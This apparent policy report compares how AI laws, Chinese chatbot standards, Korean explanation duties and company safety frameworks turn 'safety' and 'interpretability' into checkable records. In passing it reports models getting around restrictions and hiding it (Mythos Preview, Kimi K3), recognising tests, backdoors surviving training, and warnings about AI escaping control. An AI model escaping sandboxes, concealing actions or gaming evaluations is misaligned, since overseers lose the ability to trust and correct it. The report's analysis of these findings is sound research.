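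GSA's drafts favored the customer on that question. The March draft barred an AI system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", and Letson and colleagues found the provision largely unchanged in June. A vendor would have given the agency its acceptable use policy to count as transparent, but could not have relied on the model to enforce it. The drafts did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights, so a refusal learned in training could apparently have stayed, while one added by a separate filter might have had to be removed. An agency couldn't tell which kind it was from the refusal alone, but the vendor could start to find out by switching off the filter and repeating the request.

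## China's content tests and South Korea's explanation duty

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so a translator could have used it in both names when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. China's chatbot rules set numerical thresholds for *anquan*. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a company has to show that enough of the chatbot's answers are acceptable and that it refuses enough forbidden questions.

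The numbers come from a national standard, GB/T 45654, published in English translation as State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The Chinese drafters used "security" in their English title, but the translators mostly chose "safety" because they considered the standard to be mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse. Neither word fits everything in the standard. It covers data theft and hidden backdoors, but also sexist answers, bad medical information and incitement to overthrow the socialist system, which few alignment researchers would call a safety problem.

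### How the standard turns safety into a score

The first version was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the standards committee TC260. GB/T 45654 built on it and took effect on 1 November 2025. A catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* lists the standard as "recommended", but Pi, Li and Singh (2026) describe it in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* as the de facto benchmark for companies that need the regulator's approval. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

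An appendix lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

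The company then builds a keyword list and three banks of questions:

| What the company builds | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list for checking training data and answers | 10,000 keywords, updated weekly | None |
| Questions that test for all 31 risks | 2,000, updated monthly | At least 90% of sampled answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, updated monthly | At least 95% of the sample refused |
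| Questions the model should answer | 500, updated monthly | At most 5% of the sample refused |

The last bank includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions. The 90% pass mark is in the standard's main text, while the refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". Under the appendix's method, though, a service that misses any of those rates is non-compliant.

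Suppose a company tests a homework chatbot. Its staff read the answers to 1,000 questions and find a risk in 70 of them. A second check, by software, flags 85 answers out of 1,000. The pass rates are

- staff: 930/1,000 = 93%
- software: 915/1,000 = 91.5%.

Both are above 90%. The company then samples 300 questions from each of the other two banks. The chatbot refuses 288 of the forbidden questions, or 96%, which is enough. But it fails because it also refuses 18 of the legitimate questions, or 6%, and the limit is 15.

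The company retrains the chatbot to refuse less often. It now refuses only 11 legitimate questions but answers 17 forbidden ones. That leaves 283 correct refusals, two short of the required 285. The company has to keep adjusting the model until it meets both limits at once.

China's 90% pass mark is a much clearer test than NIST's suggestion that a company demonstrate safety within its own risk tolerance, and it is the same for every company. But the 90% is an average over all the risks. A bank of 2,000 questions can include as few as 50 on gender discrimination. A chatbot that gave sexist answers to all 50 and good answers to the rest would score about 97.5%.

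The company also writes the questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, and doesn't explicitly require the company to keep those questions out of the final test. A high score could therefore partly reflect training on the test questions.

The standard comes closest to a model's internals when it requires regular inspections for backdoors. It doesn't say how to look for them, and an assessor checks for a technical plan and inspection records. It suggests fine-tuning as one remedy, although *Sleeper Agents* found that standard safety training could leave a backdoor in place.

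A separate clause on "service transparency" requires the provider to say on its homepage, or somewhere similarly prominent, whom the service is for and what it is suitable for. The provider must also tell users about the service's limitations, the personal information it collects, and "summary information" on its models and algorithms. A short paragraph could cover all of this without explaining any of the service's answers.

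### What officials see when a company files

Companies submit their evidence through a filing system called *beian* (备案), run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The system started in 2022 with recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose what appears in a news feed, and later expanded to generative AI.

The first public filings revealed very little. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, give the example of the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform. Its filing amounted to this formula:

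score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate.

As they point out, someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed that. They also studied screenshots in the registry's user manual and found that officials receive more information than the public does. Companies had to name the datasets they trained on, state whether the algorithm used biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. The government doesn't appear to have received the algorithms or their code, though some observers had assumed it did. In one reported meeting, staff from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had to explain their technology to CAC officials with metaphors and simplified language.

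Generative models that the public can use go through a second, stricter filing. The pseudonymous writer Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers about it in 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Companies submit a self-assessment, a user agreement, their rules for labelling data, their keyword list and their test questions. They also create accounts so that officials, or possibly outside contractors, can try the model before release. If the officials aren't satisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds.

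Scholars disagree about whether this is a simple registration or a licence. The lawyers' accounts suggest a licence, at least for public chatbots, because officials could keep a model offline until they approved of its behaviour. The procedure was informal and changed often, so companies' experiences may have differed.

A test account gives officials only black-box access. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected the officials' tests to focus on content, though the CAC doesn't publish what it tests.

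Pi and colleagues compared the rules with 5,822 public entries filed by November 2025. Companies fill in a different self-assessment for each type of algorithm, and the technical details can include the model's architecture and data sources. The public can see the algorithm's name and category, the company, the product, its purpose and a filing number. The CAC releases these entries in batches of Word documents, with no way to search them all at once. Pi and colleagues doubt whether officials have the capacity to verify such detailed submissions, and could not observe how officials check them.

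Outsiders can still learn about the industry from the registry. About 88% of the entries were for generative AI, and 76% of the companies had filed only one algorithm. DeepSeek first appeared in June 2024, seven months before it released the model that made it famous. These facts describe companies, as do the scores in Wan and colleagues' transparency index.

Pi and colleagues contrast China's system, which checks information that it mostly keeps from the public, with Britain's register of algorithms in central government. The British register publishes much fuller records, but no outside body verifies them. The entry for a police tool that assesses the risk of domestic abuse included a promise of an impact assessment before the tool's launch. By 2025 nobody had added the assessment, and readers could learn only from other sources that the project was on hold.

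### Official warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials have also begun to use *anquan* for something much closer to what alignment researchers worry about. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the change through several documents:

- September 2024: a safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance says that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, and could compete with humans for control.
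- September 2025: an expanded version adds that AI could make a sudden leap in intelligence first, and adopts "preventing loss of control" as a principle.
- May 2026: guidelines for AI agents list "operational loss of control" as a risk and tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour.
- July 2026: President Xi Jinping says AI should "always remain under human control".

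*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), a November essay on global AI governance in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, went further, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and it might even threaten human survival.

It is unclear how much weight to give the essay. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The essay doesn't call for slower development, and most of it is about international cooperation and the gap between rich and poor countries.

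GB/T 45654 doesn't include loss of control among its 31 risks, and its question banks test what a model says, not what it does with access to a computer. In August 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. A model could do that and still reach the standard's pass mark of 90% acceptable answers. That pass mark would also be too low for a test of escape attempts, since a developer could hardly accept a model that tried to escape in one run out of ten.

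The May guidelines are more relevant, but they call for better capabilities, and a developer could point to almost any improvement. Officials may also test for loss of control without announcing it, and China is working on broader AI legislation that could add a requirement. For now, the CAC has a published method for judging whether a chatbot insults a national hero but no comparable method for judging whether an agent will stop when told to.

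### South Korea's three sets of duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides it into three tracks: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety for frontier models, and broader duties for high-impact systems. "High-impact" covers uses, including medical care, loans and recruitment, that could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

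The transparency rules require a company to tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI. The company must also label the output of generative systems, and clearly label realistic fake images, audio and video. A banner and a watermark could satisfy most of these requirements. Users would learn that AI was involved, which is useful when a video might be fake, but not how the system works.

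The safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly the threshold California uses. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. As in California, a developer could meet these duties without studying the model's internals.

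Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials called these frontier duties a world first. That is true only outside the EU, whose duties for the most advanced models had applied since August 2025. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, in which case both sets of duties apply.

### Explanation as far as technically feasible

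The duty to explain applies to high-impact AI. An operator must make and carry out a plan to explain, as far as is technically feasible, the system's final result and the main criteria behind it, and to give an overview of the training data. The Act also states a general principle that people affected by AI should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation, as far as is technically and reasonably possible.

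Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a more detailed draft decree that the ministry released in September 2025. Under the draft, operators would publish the main points of their explanation plan on their websites, except for trade secrets, and keep records of their actions for five years. In December the ministry said it would adopt the decree largely as drafted, according to Yoo's (2025) *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* reports that a government agency published practical guidelines on high-impact AI on the day the Act took effect.

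An inspector would therefore probably start with a plan, a web page and a file. If the CV-screening vendor from the EU example sold its tool in South Korea, its explanation to a rejected applicant might look like this:

| Part of the explanation | What the vendor could say | Is it feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| Final result | The CV scored 64, and the cut-off was 75 | Yes |
| Main criteria | The model considers skills, job titles and experience | Partly |
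| Training data | Recruiters' past decisions about whom to interview | Yes |

The middle row is the difficult one because the vendor knows which factors it intended the model to use, but not all the factors the network learned to use.

The vendor may still have to explain more than its intentions. Scoring the CV again without the career break, as in the EU example, is technically feasible and takes little effort, so a regulator could reasonably argue that the Act requires something like it. The Act doesn't require a complete account of the network's computation, which isn't feasible, so a model that nobody can fully explain can stay on the market if its operator explains what it can. The operator's other duties, such as human oversight and keeping records, have no exception for what isn't feasible.

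The duty also depends on whose abilities determine what is "feasible". If the word refers to the state of research, the duty will grow as interpretability improves, much as the EU Code's requirement for state-of-the-art evaluations could. If it refers to what a particular company can do, a company with no interpretability staff would have to explain less than one that had hired some. Either way, a vendor that chose a simple decision tree could be asked to explain every decision fully, while a competitor with an opaque network could give only a partial explanation. A law that permits neural networks for hiring can't easily avoid this limit, but the limit gives companies little reason to choose a model they can explain.

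The applicant may also struggle to rely on the duty, because the law places it on companies that develop AI or provide products and services with it. A retailer that only uses the tool for its own hiring would probably count as a user, and the rejected applicant as an "affected person". The vendor could then carry out much of its plan by explaining the scores to the retailer.

Enforcement is mild so far. A company that fails to explain would normally face an order to correct the problem, and a fine only if it ignored the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Yoo reports that the ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement and a temporary halt to fines.

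## Company safety frameworks and system cards

State laws such as California's make large developers follow their own published frameworks, but let them decide when a model is safe enough to release. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and reports that twelve developers had published one by late 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first three.

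### How a model becomes safe enough to release

All three companies start with capability thresholds, such as whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. If a model crosses a threshold, the company is supposed to have matching safeguards. "Safe enough" is therefore a judgement about a model together with its safeguards. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, but organisations have to apply for Mythos.

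| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | "High" and "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical" and, since April 2026, "Tracked" Capability Levels |
| Test | Whether the benefits justify the risks | Whether safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risks | Whether a written safety case is good enough |
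| Who decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
| Role of interpretability | Supporting evidence | Mainly a research aim | Mainly a research aim |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has one column for what the company plans to do at each threshold and another for what the whole industry should do. According to the industry column, developers should provide "a strong argument" that their models won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for some thresholds, but doesn't promise to follow the industry column unilaterally.

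Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and a broader Risk Report every three to six months. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve a Risk Report if a major reason for going ahead is that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. The policy requires outside review only if the trust asks for it, or if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the published report is heavily redacted.

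Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. For a Critical capability, it also needs safeguards during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of this version, pointed out that the company had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities.

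That gap became a practical problem in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical model. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI described stronger safeguards in the same post. The company was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

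OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument about risk, backed by evidence, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. For now, OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star".

Google DeepMind cannot broadly deploy a model until an internal body has approved a documented safety case, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. The company's current text is *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it an improvement but describes the new governance section as thin and the framework as still dependent on internal judgement.

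### Looser promises, and separate documents for the law

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

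Anthropic also wrote that month that under the old approach it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep a commitment it wouldn't follow. But GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to say about itself. Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on for important decisions, and that the new policy's basic principle was flexibility. Both can be right, because people can be entitled to rely on a promise even if it was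 unwise.

Anthropic and OpenAI also keep separate documents for legal requirements. Anthropic explains in a footnote to its policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that matches its practices to California's law and the EU Code, while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond the law. States may therefore find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary document.

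### Where interpretability appears

Anthropic's plan for models that could automate research includes assessing their alignment by "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability". The details were in a goal on its safety roadmap, a public list of targets that the company describes as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the text of its goal to use interpretability, by 1 October 2026, to learn something that behavioural tests alone could not show. Anthropic had high confidence in achieving the rest of its alignment assessments but only moderate confidence in this part. It warned that interpretability work on a new frontier model might not be finished before release, so finishing it may not be a condition of release.

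On 19 October, Anthropic retired its public interpretability goal while it considered which alignment goals work best. But it reported that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments, and that all its recent system cards included evidence from it.

Axios reported in August that OpenAI was giving more computing power to research on how its systems reason and act. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists sandboxes, alignment tests and close monitoring of behaviour as safeguards before public release. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a first defence against deception. This monitoring doesn't require access to the model's activations.

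### From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the 2026 models

The best evidence that interpretability keeps its research meaning inside a company is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Before the release, researchers compared the model's activations at early and late stages of training, using scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. Patterns linked to fake or suspicious situations had become stronger. The researchers then suppressed such patterns and ran the tests again. If *h* is an activation and *v* is the pattern, the edited activation is

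*h*′ = *h* − *αv*,

where *α* sets the strength of the change. Like activation patching, this is a causal test, and the misbehaviour it revealed changed how people should read the model's original score of 0%. Anthropic still released the model, so the finding informed the assessment without blocking the release.

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a different use of interpretability. Early versions of the model occasionally got around restrictions and then hid what they had done. Their written reasoning sometimes left it unclear whether they represented these actions as deceptive. Anthropic found that internal features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes. On its own, this is weaker evidence than the Sonnet experiment, because an active feature need not have caused the behaviour. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos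 Preview because of its cybersecurity capabilities, not because of these findings.

By August 2026, the company had a more formal argument into which such findings could fit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about the risk from misalignment. The third is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Anthropic supports it with:

- its experience with earlier models
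- its experience with training processes deliberately designed to produce misaligned models
- an analysis of how it trained the models in question
- its alignment assessment of those models.

Interpretability and behavioural tests both contribute to the alignment assessment, which is one of the four supports for one claim. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which is the problem the Sonnet experiment exposed.

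How much a reassuring result should count depends on how often the assessment would catch a misaligned model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of severe misalignment is 10% before the assessment, and that the assessment wrongly flags 5% of well-aligned models. If it catches a fraction *d* of misaligned ones, the chance that a model is misaligned despite a clean result is

0.1(1 − *d*) / [0.1(1 − *d*) + 0.9 × 0.95].

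The risk falls to about 2% if *d* is 80%, but only to about 9% if *d* is 20%. Researchers can estimate *d* by training models to be misaligned and checking whether the assessment catches them. Anthropic has done this, but less extensively than it intended when it set the roadmap goal.

Anthropic's overall rating of misalignment risk has also changed. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still rated the alignment risk of the company's most capable public model "very low". By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low". Anthropic released that model as well, so a "very low" rating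 was evidently not required for release.

In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). That month its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it", and also on careful training and developers' willingness to hold a model back.

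This record counts against the view that compliance has made "interpretability" meaningless. Anthropic studied its models' internals although none of the laws in the earlier sections specifically required it, and it published a result that made its test look worse. But the evidence comes mostly from one company, which also chose the experiments and decided how much they mattered.

### What outsiders have measured

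Outside assessments mostly score these companies on what they publish. In Wan and colleagues' 2025 transparency index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored below 50 out of 100, while IBM scored 95.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies on safety in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public information and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. The other five, including xAI and Meta, received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling much more capable systems.

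The grades depend on the experts' judgement, and the institute has a position in the debate. Still, the two indexes measure different things. IBM leads the first and wasn't among the companies graded in the second, so its high score is little evidence of whether its models are safe.

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), a study of company frameworks from the French nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues searched documents from more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each measure in the Code's third draft. They presented the results as evidence of precedent and stated that the results were not a test of legal compliance.

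A later SaferAI study, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries, so it didn't test compliance with the Code either. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified the capabilities at which development would pause.

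These scores measure written commitments. A company could raise its score by adding a numerical limit, even if it couldn't reliably tell whether a model exceeded that limit. It could also do useful safety work that isn't in its framework, as Anthropic might if it continues its interpretability research without a public goal.

### Safety scores that track capability

System cards also contain many benchmark scores, and a high score on a "safety" benchmark can be misleading. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They combined each model's results on ordinary capability benchmarks into one number:

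capability score = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*b*ₙ,

where each *b* is a benchmark result and the weights *w* capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings.

Scores on many safety benchmarks were closely correlated with model capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore raise its safety score just by training a more capable model. On other measures, such as tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models scored as less safe because they contained more information that could help with weapons.

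A correlation makes a benchmark score poor evidence that a developer has done any specific safety work. The benchmark can still be useful, since people benefit from models that repeat fewer misconceptions.

The 2025 MASK benchmark, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, separates honesty from accuracy. A tester first establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

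The Opus 5.5 system card reports a test in which refusal of malicious requests did not improve with capability. Anthropic ran the model as a coding and computer-use agent without its usual additional safeguards. Of the models tested, it refused malicious requests least often, but helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks most often. Reporting both results is more informative than a single safety score because it shows the tradeoff between helpfulness and refusals.

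### What "safe" means to a customer

Under US consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. The company need not have intended to mislead anyone, and accurate small print doesn't necessarily correct a false headline. If a company tells parents that a chatbot is safe for teenagers, the claim is judged by what a reasonable parent would understand it to mean, not by the company's own safety thresholds.

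Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). They also say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

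Few of these harms would cross a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, which focuses on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework's 2025 version and now handles it through other policies (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). A model could therefore meet the framework's standard for release and still be unsafe in the sense the states mean. OpenAI could fairly answer that it never meant one document to cover every harm.

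The FTC is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, and it reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models (Axios, October 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

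The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. In such a case, it could compare a company's public statements with its internal test results and incident records. It could show that a product harmed people without explaining the model's computation.

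## Why the meanings differ, and whether that is a loss

Most of the documents in the earlier sections accept records, scores or notices as evidence that a system is transparent, interpretable or safe. Three theories could explain why, one from a sociologist, one from an accounting scholar and one from a group that includes philosophers. They make different predictions, so the cases can help show which theory fits best.

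### Companies help shape the law they follow

US civil rights laws banned discrimination but gave few details about what employers had to do. Employers responded by introducing grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. In *Working Law*, the sociologist Lauren Edelman (2016) argued that companies, and later courts, came to see these measures as signs of compliance, even where discrimination continued. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the law gets part of its meaning from the organisations it is supposed to regulate.

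*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer from the mere presence of such structures that an employer hadn't discriminated. They deferred most when the plaintiffs had little power, and when the legal theory required them to rule on unobservable features of the organisation. Judges can't easily observe what a neural network computes either, so the theory predicts that they will defer a lot to AI companies' paperwork.

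*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of ethics professionals' work inside technology companies, argues that AI policy is already subject to this process. It draws on Ari Waldman's research on privacy law, where regulators first treat a company's structures as evidence of compliance and may later treat them as compliance itself.

California's SB 53 fits the early part of Edelman's theory well. Developers invented frontier AI frameworks, and the legislature then required them. But the state hasn't yet treated a framework as proof of good conduct. OpenAI had one, and Attorney General Bonta still sued the company over its safeguards. A ruling that accepts the framework as a good defense would support the theory, while one that instead judges OpenAI by what it did would count against it.

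Article 13 of the EU AI Act is harder to explain this way, because the Commission proposed its wording in 2021, before companies had built procedures to comply with it. Companies may have lobbied over the text, but lobbying is a more direct influence than the slow process Edelman described.

Companies' own compliance practices seem more likely to shape what authorities accept as "sufficiently transparent" once the duty starts. *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, by Damen, Wiersma and colleagues at the consultancy Protiviti, already recommends explainable AI as a tool for internal auditors. If enough companies adopt such tools, an authority might accept the tools' output without asking whether it is accurate.

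Structures that companies design for themselves can also work. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's book, raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be an example, because the company designed the process and still published a result that made its own test look worse.

### Auditors need something they can check

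In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) traced the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and argued that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver. A summary from LSE, Power's university, describes a shift from direct government control to regulators and organisations' own internal controls. Organisations introduced numerical measures of performance so that outsiders could inspect them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) applies these ideas to AI and quotes his description of an audit as "an active process of making things auditable".

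On this theory, the evidence will consist of records, scores and signatures no matter which word a law uses or who writes the law. China is a useful test because its internet regulator can keep a chatbot offline until it approves of the chatbot's answers, so it has little need to defer to companies. Yet the national standard still turned *anquan* into pass marks and a minimum number of keywords. Chinese companies helped to draft the standard, so the case doesn't rule out Edelman's theory, but it fits Power's better.

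Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, shows how someone can turn explainability into an auditable number. Pathak proposes scoring the explanation of each decision with

*Q* = 0.5*E* + 0.3*C* + 0.2*S*.

Here *E* measures how much of the prediction a few top factors account for. *C* measures whether two popular explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, rank the factors similarly, and *S* measures whether similar decisions get similar explanations over time. If a decision scored 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90 on these, then

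*Q* = 0.475 + 0.27 + 0.18 = 0.925,

which is above the threshold of 0.90 that Pathak gives for transactions over $10,000. In Pathak's case study, a fraud detection system handled 50,000 transactions a day with 98.46% accuracy, but 23% of its decisions fell below the required score on the day of an audit. That would be about 11,500 decisions a day.

An auditor could recalculate every part of this score, and a company that tracked it might notice its explanations getting worse. But two explanation methods can agree and both be misleading. Pathak cites research in which SHAP produced harmless-looking explanations for the biased predictions of specially built models. None of the three measures involves an experiment on the model's internals.

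If researchers developed an inexpensive, repeatable test of what a model computes and regulators still asked only for documents, that would be evidence against Power's theory, and company influence would be a better explanation. The EU Code of Practice already fits the theory imperfectly because it requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations, which an auditor can't check with a simple form.

*Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2021) describes how keeping an audit trail makes people inclined to keep producing one, which helps to explain why auditing spreads. In this model, auditing can enhance an organisation's values as well as undermine them. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) presents the model as an answer to critics of the original book.

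### One word for several audiences

Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) distinguishes innocent polysemy, which is a normal part of language, from strategic polysemy, which benefits the speaker because different audiences understand the word differently. Polysemy can be strategic even if the speaker doesn't intend to deceive anyone, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable and institutions reward it.

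The term "glosslighting" was coined for using a technically redefined word to evoke its familiar meaning, while keeping the option of retreating to the technical one. One of the original examples is "alignment". To the public it suggests harmony between AI and human values, but developers often measure it with something much narrower, such as a model of which answers people prefer. A company can benefit from the public meaning while committing itself only to the technical one.

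LaCroix and colleagues mainly criticise researchers and companies, so applying their theory to laws is an extension of it. The theory would predict that legislators choose words with broad appeal and rely on a narrower meaning when someone complains. The titles of the three state AI laws offer some support for this, because a voter who saw "transparency" in California's title and "safety" in the other two would probably not expect the laws to impose largely the same duties.

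NIST's framework is a poor fit for the view that these definitions retreat from a broader promise, because NIST had made no such promise. The agency published its definitions of explainability and interpretability side by side, free of charge, and explained where they came from.

The lawsuits over ChatGPT's safety for children are a less clear case. OpenAI's public reply was about protections for different age groups, which addresses the ordinary meaning of "safe". If OpenAI were glosslighting, it might have answered that the word only ever referred to the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. It could still make that argument in court.

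Ambiguity can also be useful without misleading anyone. The European Parliament and the Council wanted to change Article 13 in different ways, and the Commission's original sentence was probably vague enough for both to accept.

The theory's main weakness is that almost any vague word benefits somebody, so a critic can find strategic polysemy nearly everywhere. The best evidence against the theory would be that readers understand the narrow meaning.

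### What the law already meant

Transparency and safety were terms in law before AI researchers adopted them, so it is wrong to say that regulators "redefined" them. Sweden gave people a right to see official documents in 1766, and Busuioc and colleagues point out that transparency in EU law has long meant access to documents. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls instructions for use a familiar transparency instrument in EU product safety law. The AI Act's drafters followed that tradition when they required instructions for use under the heading of transparency.

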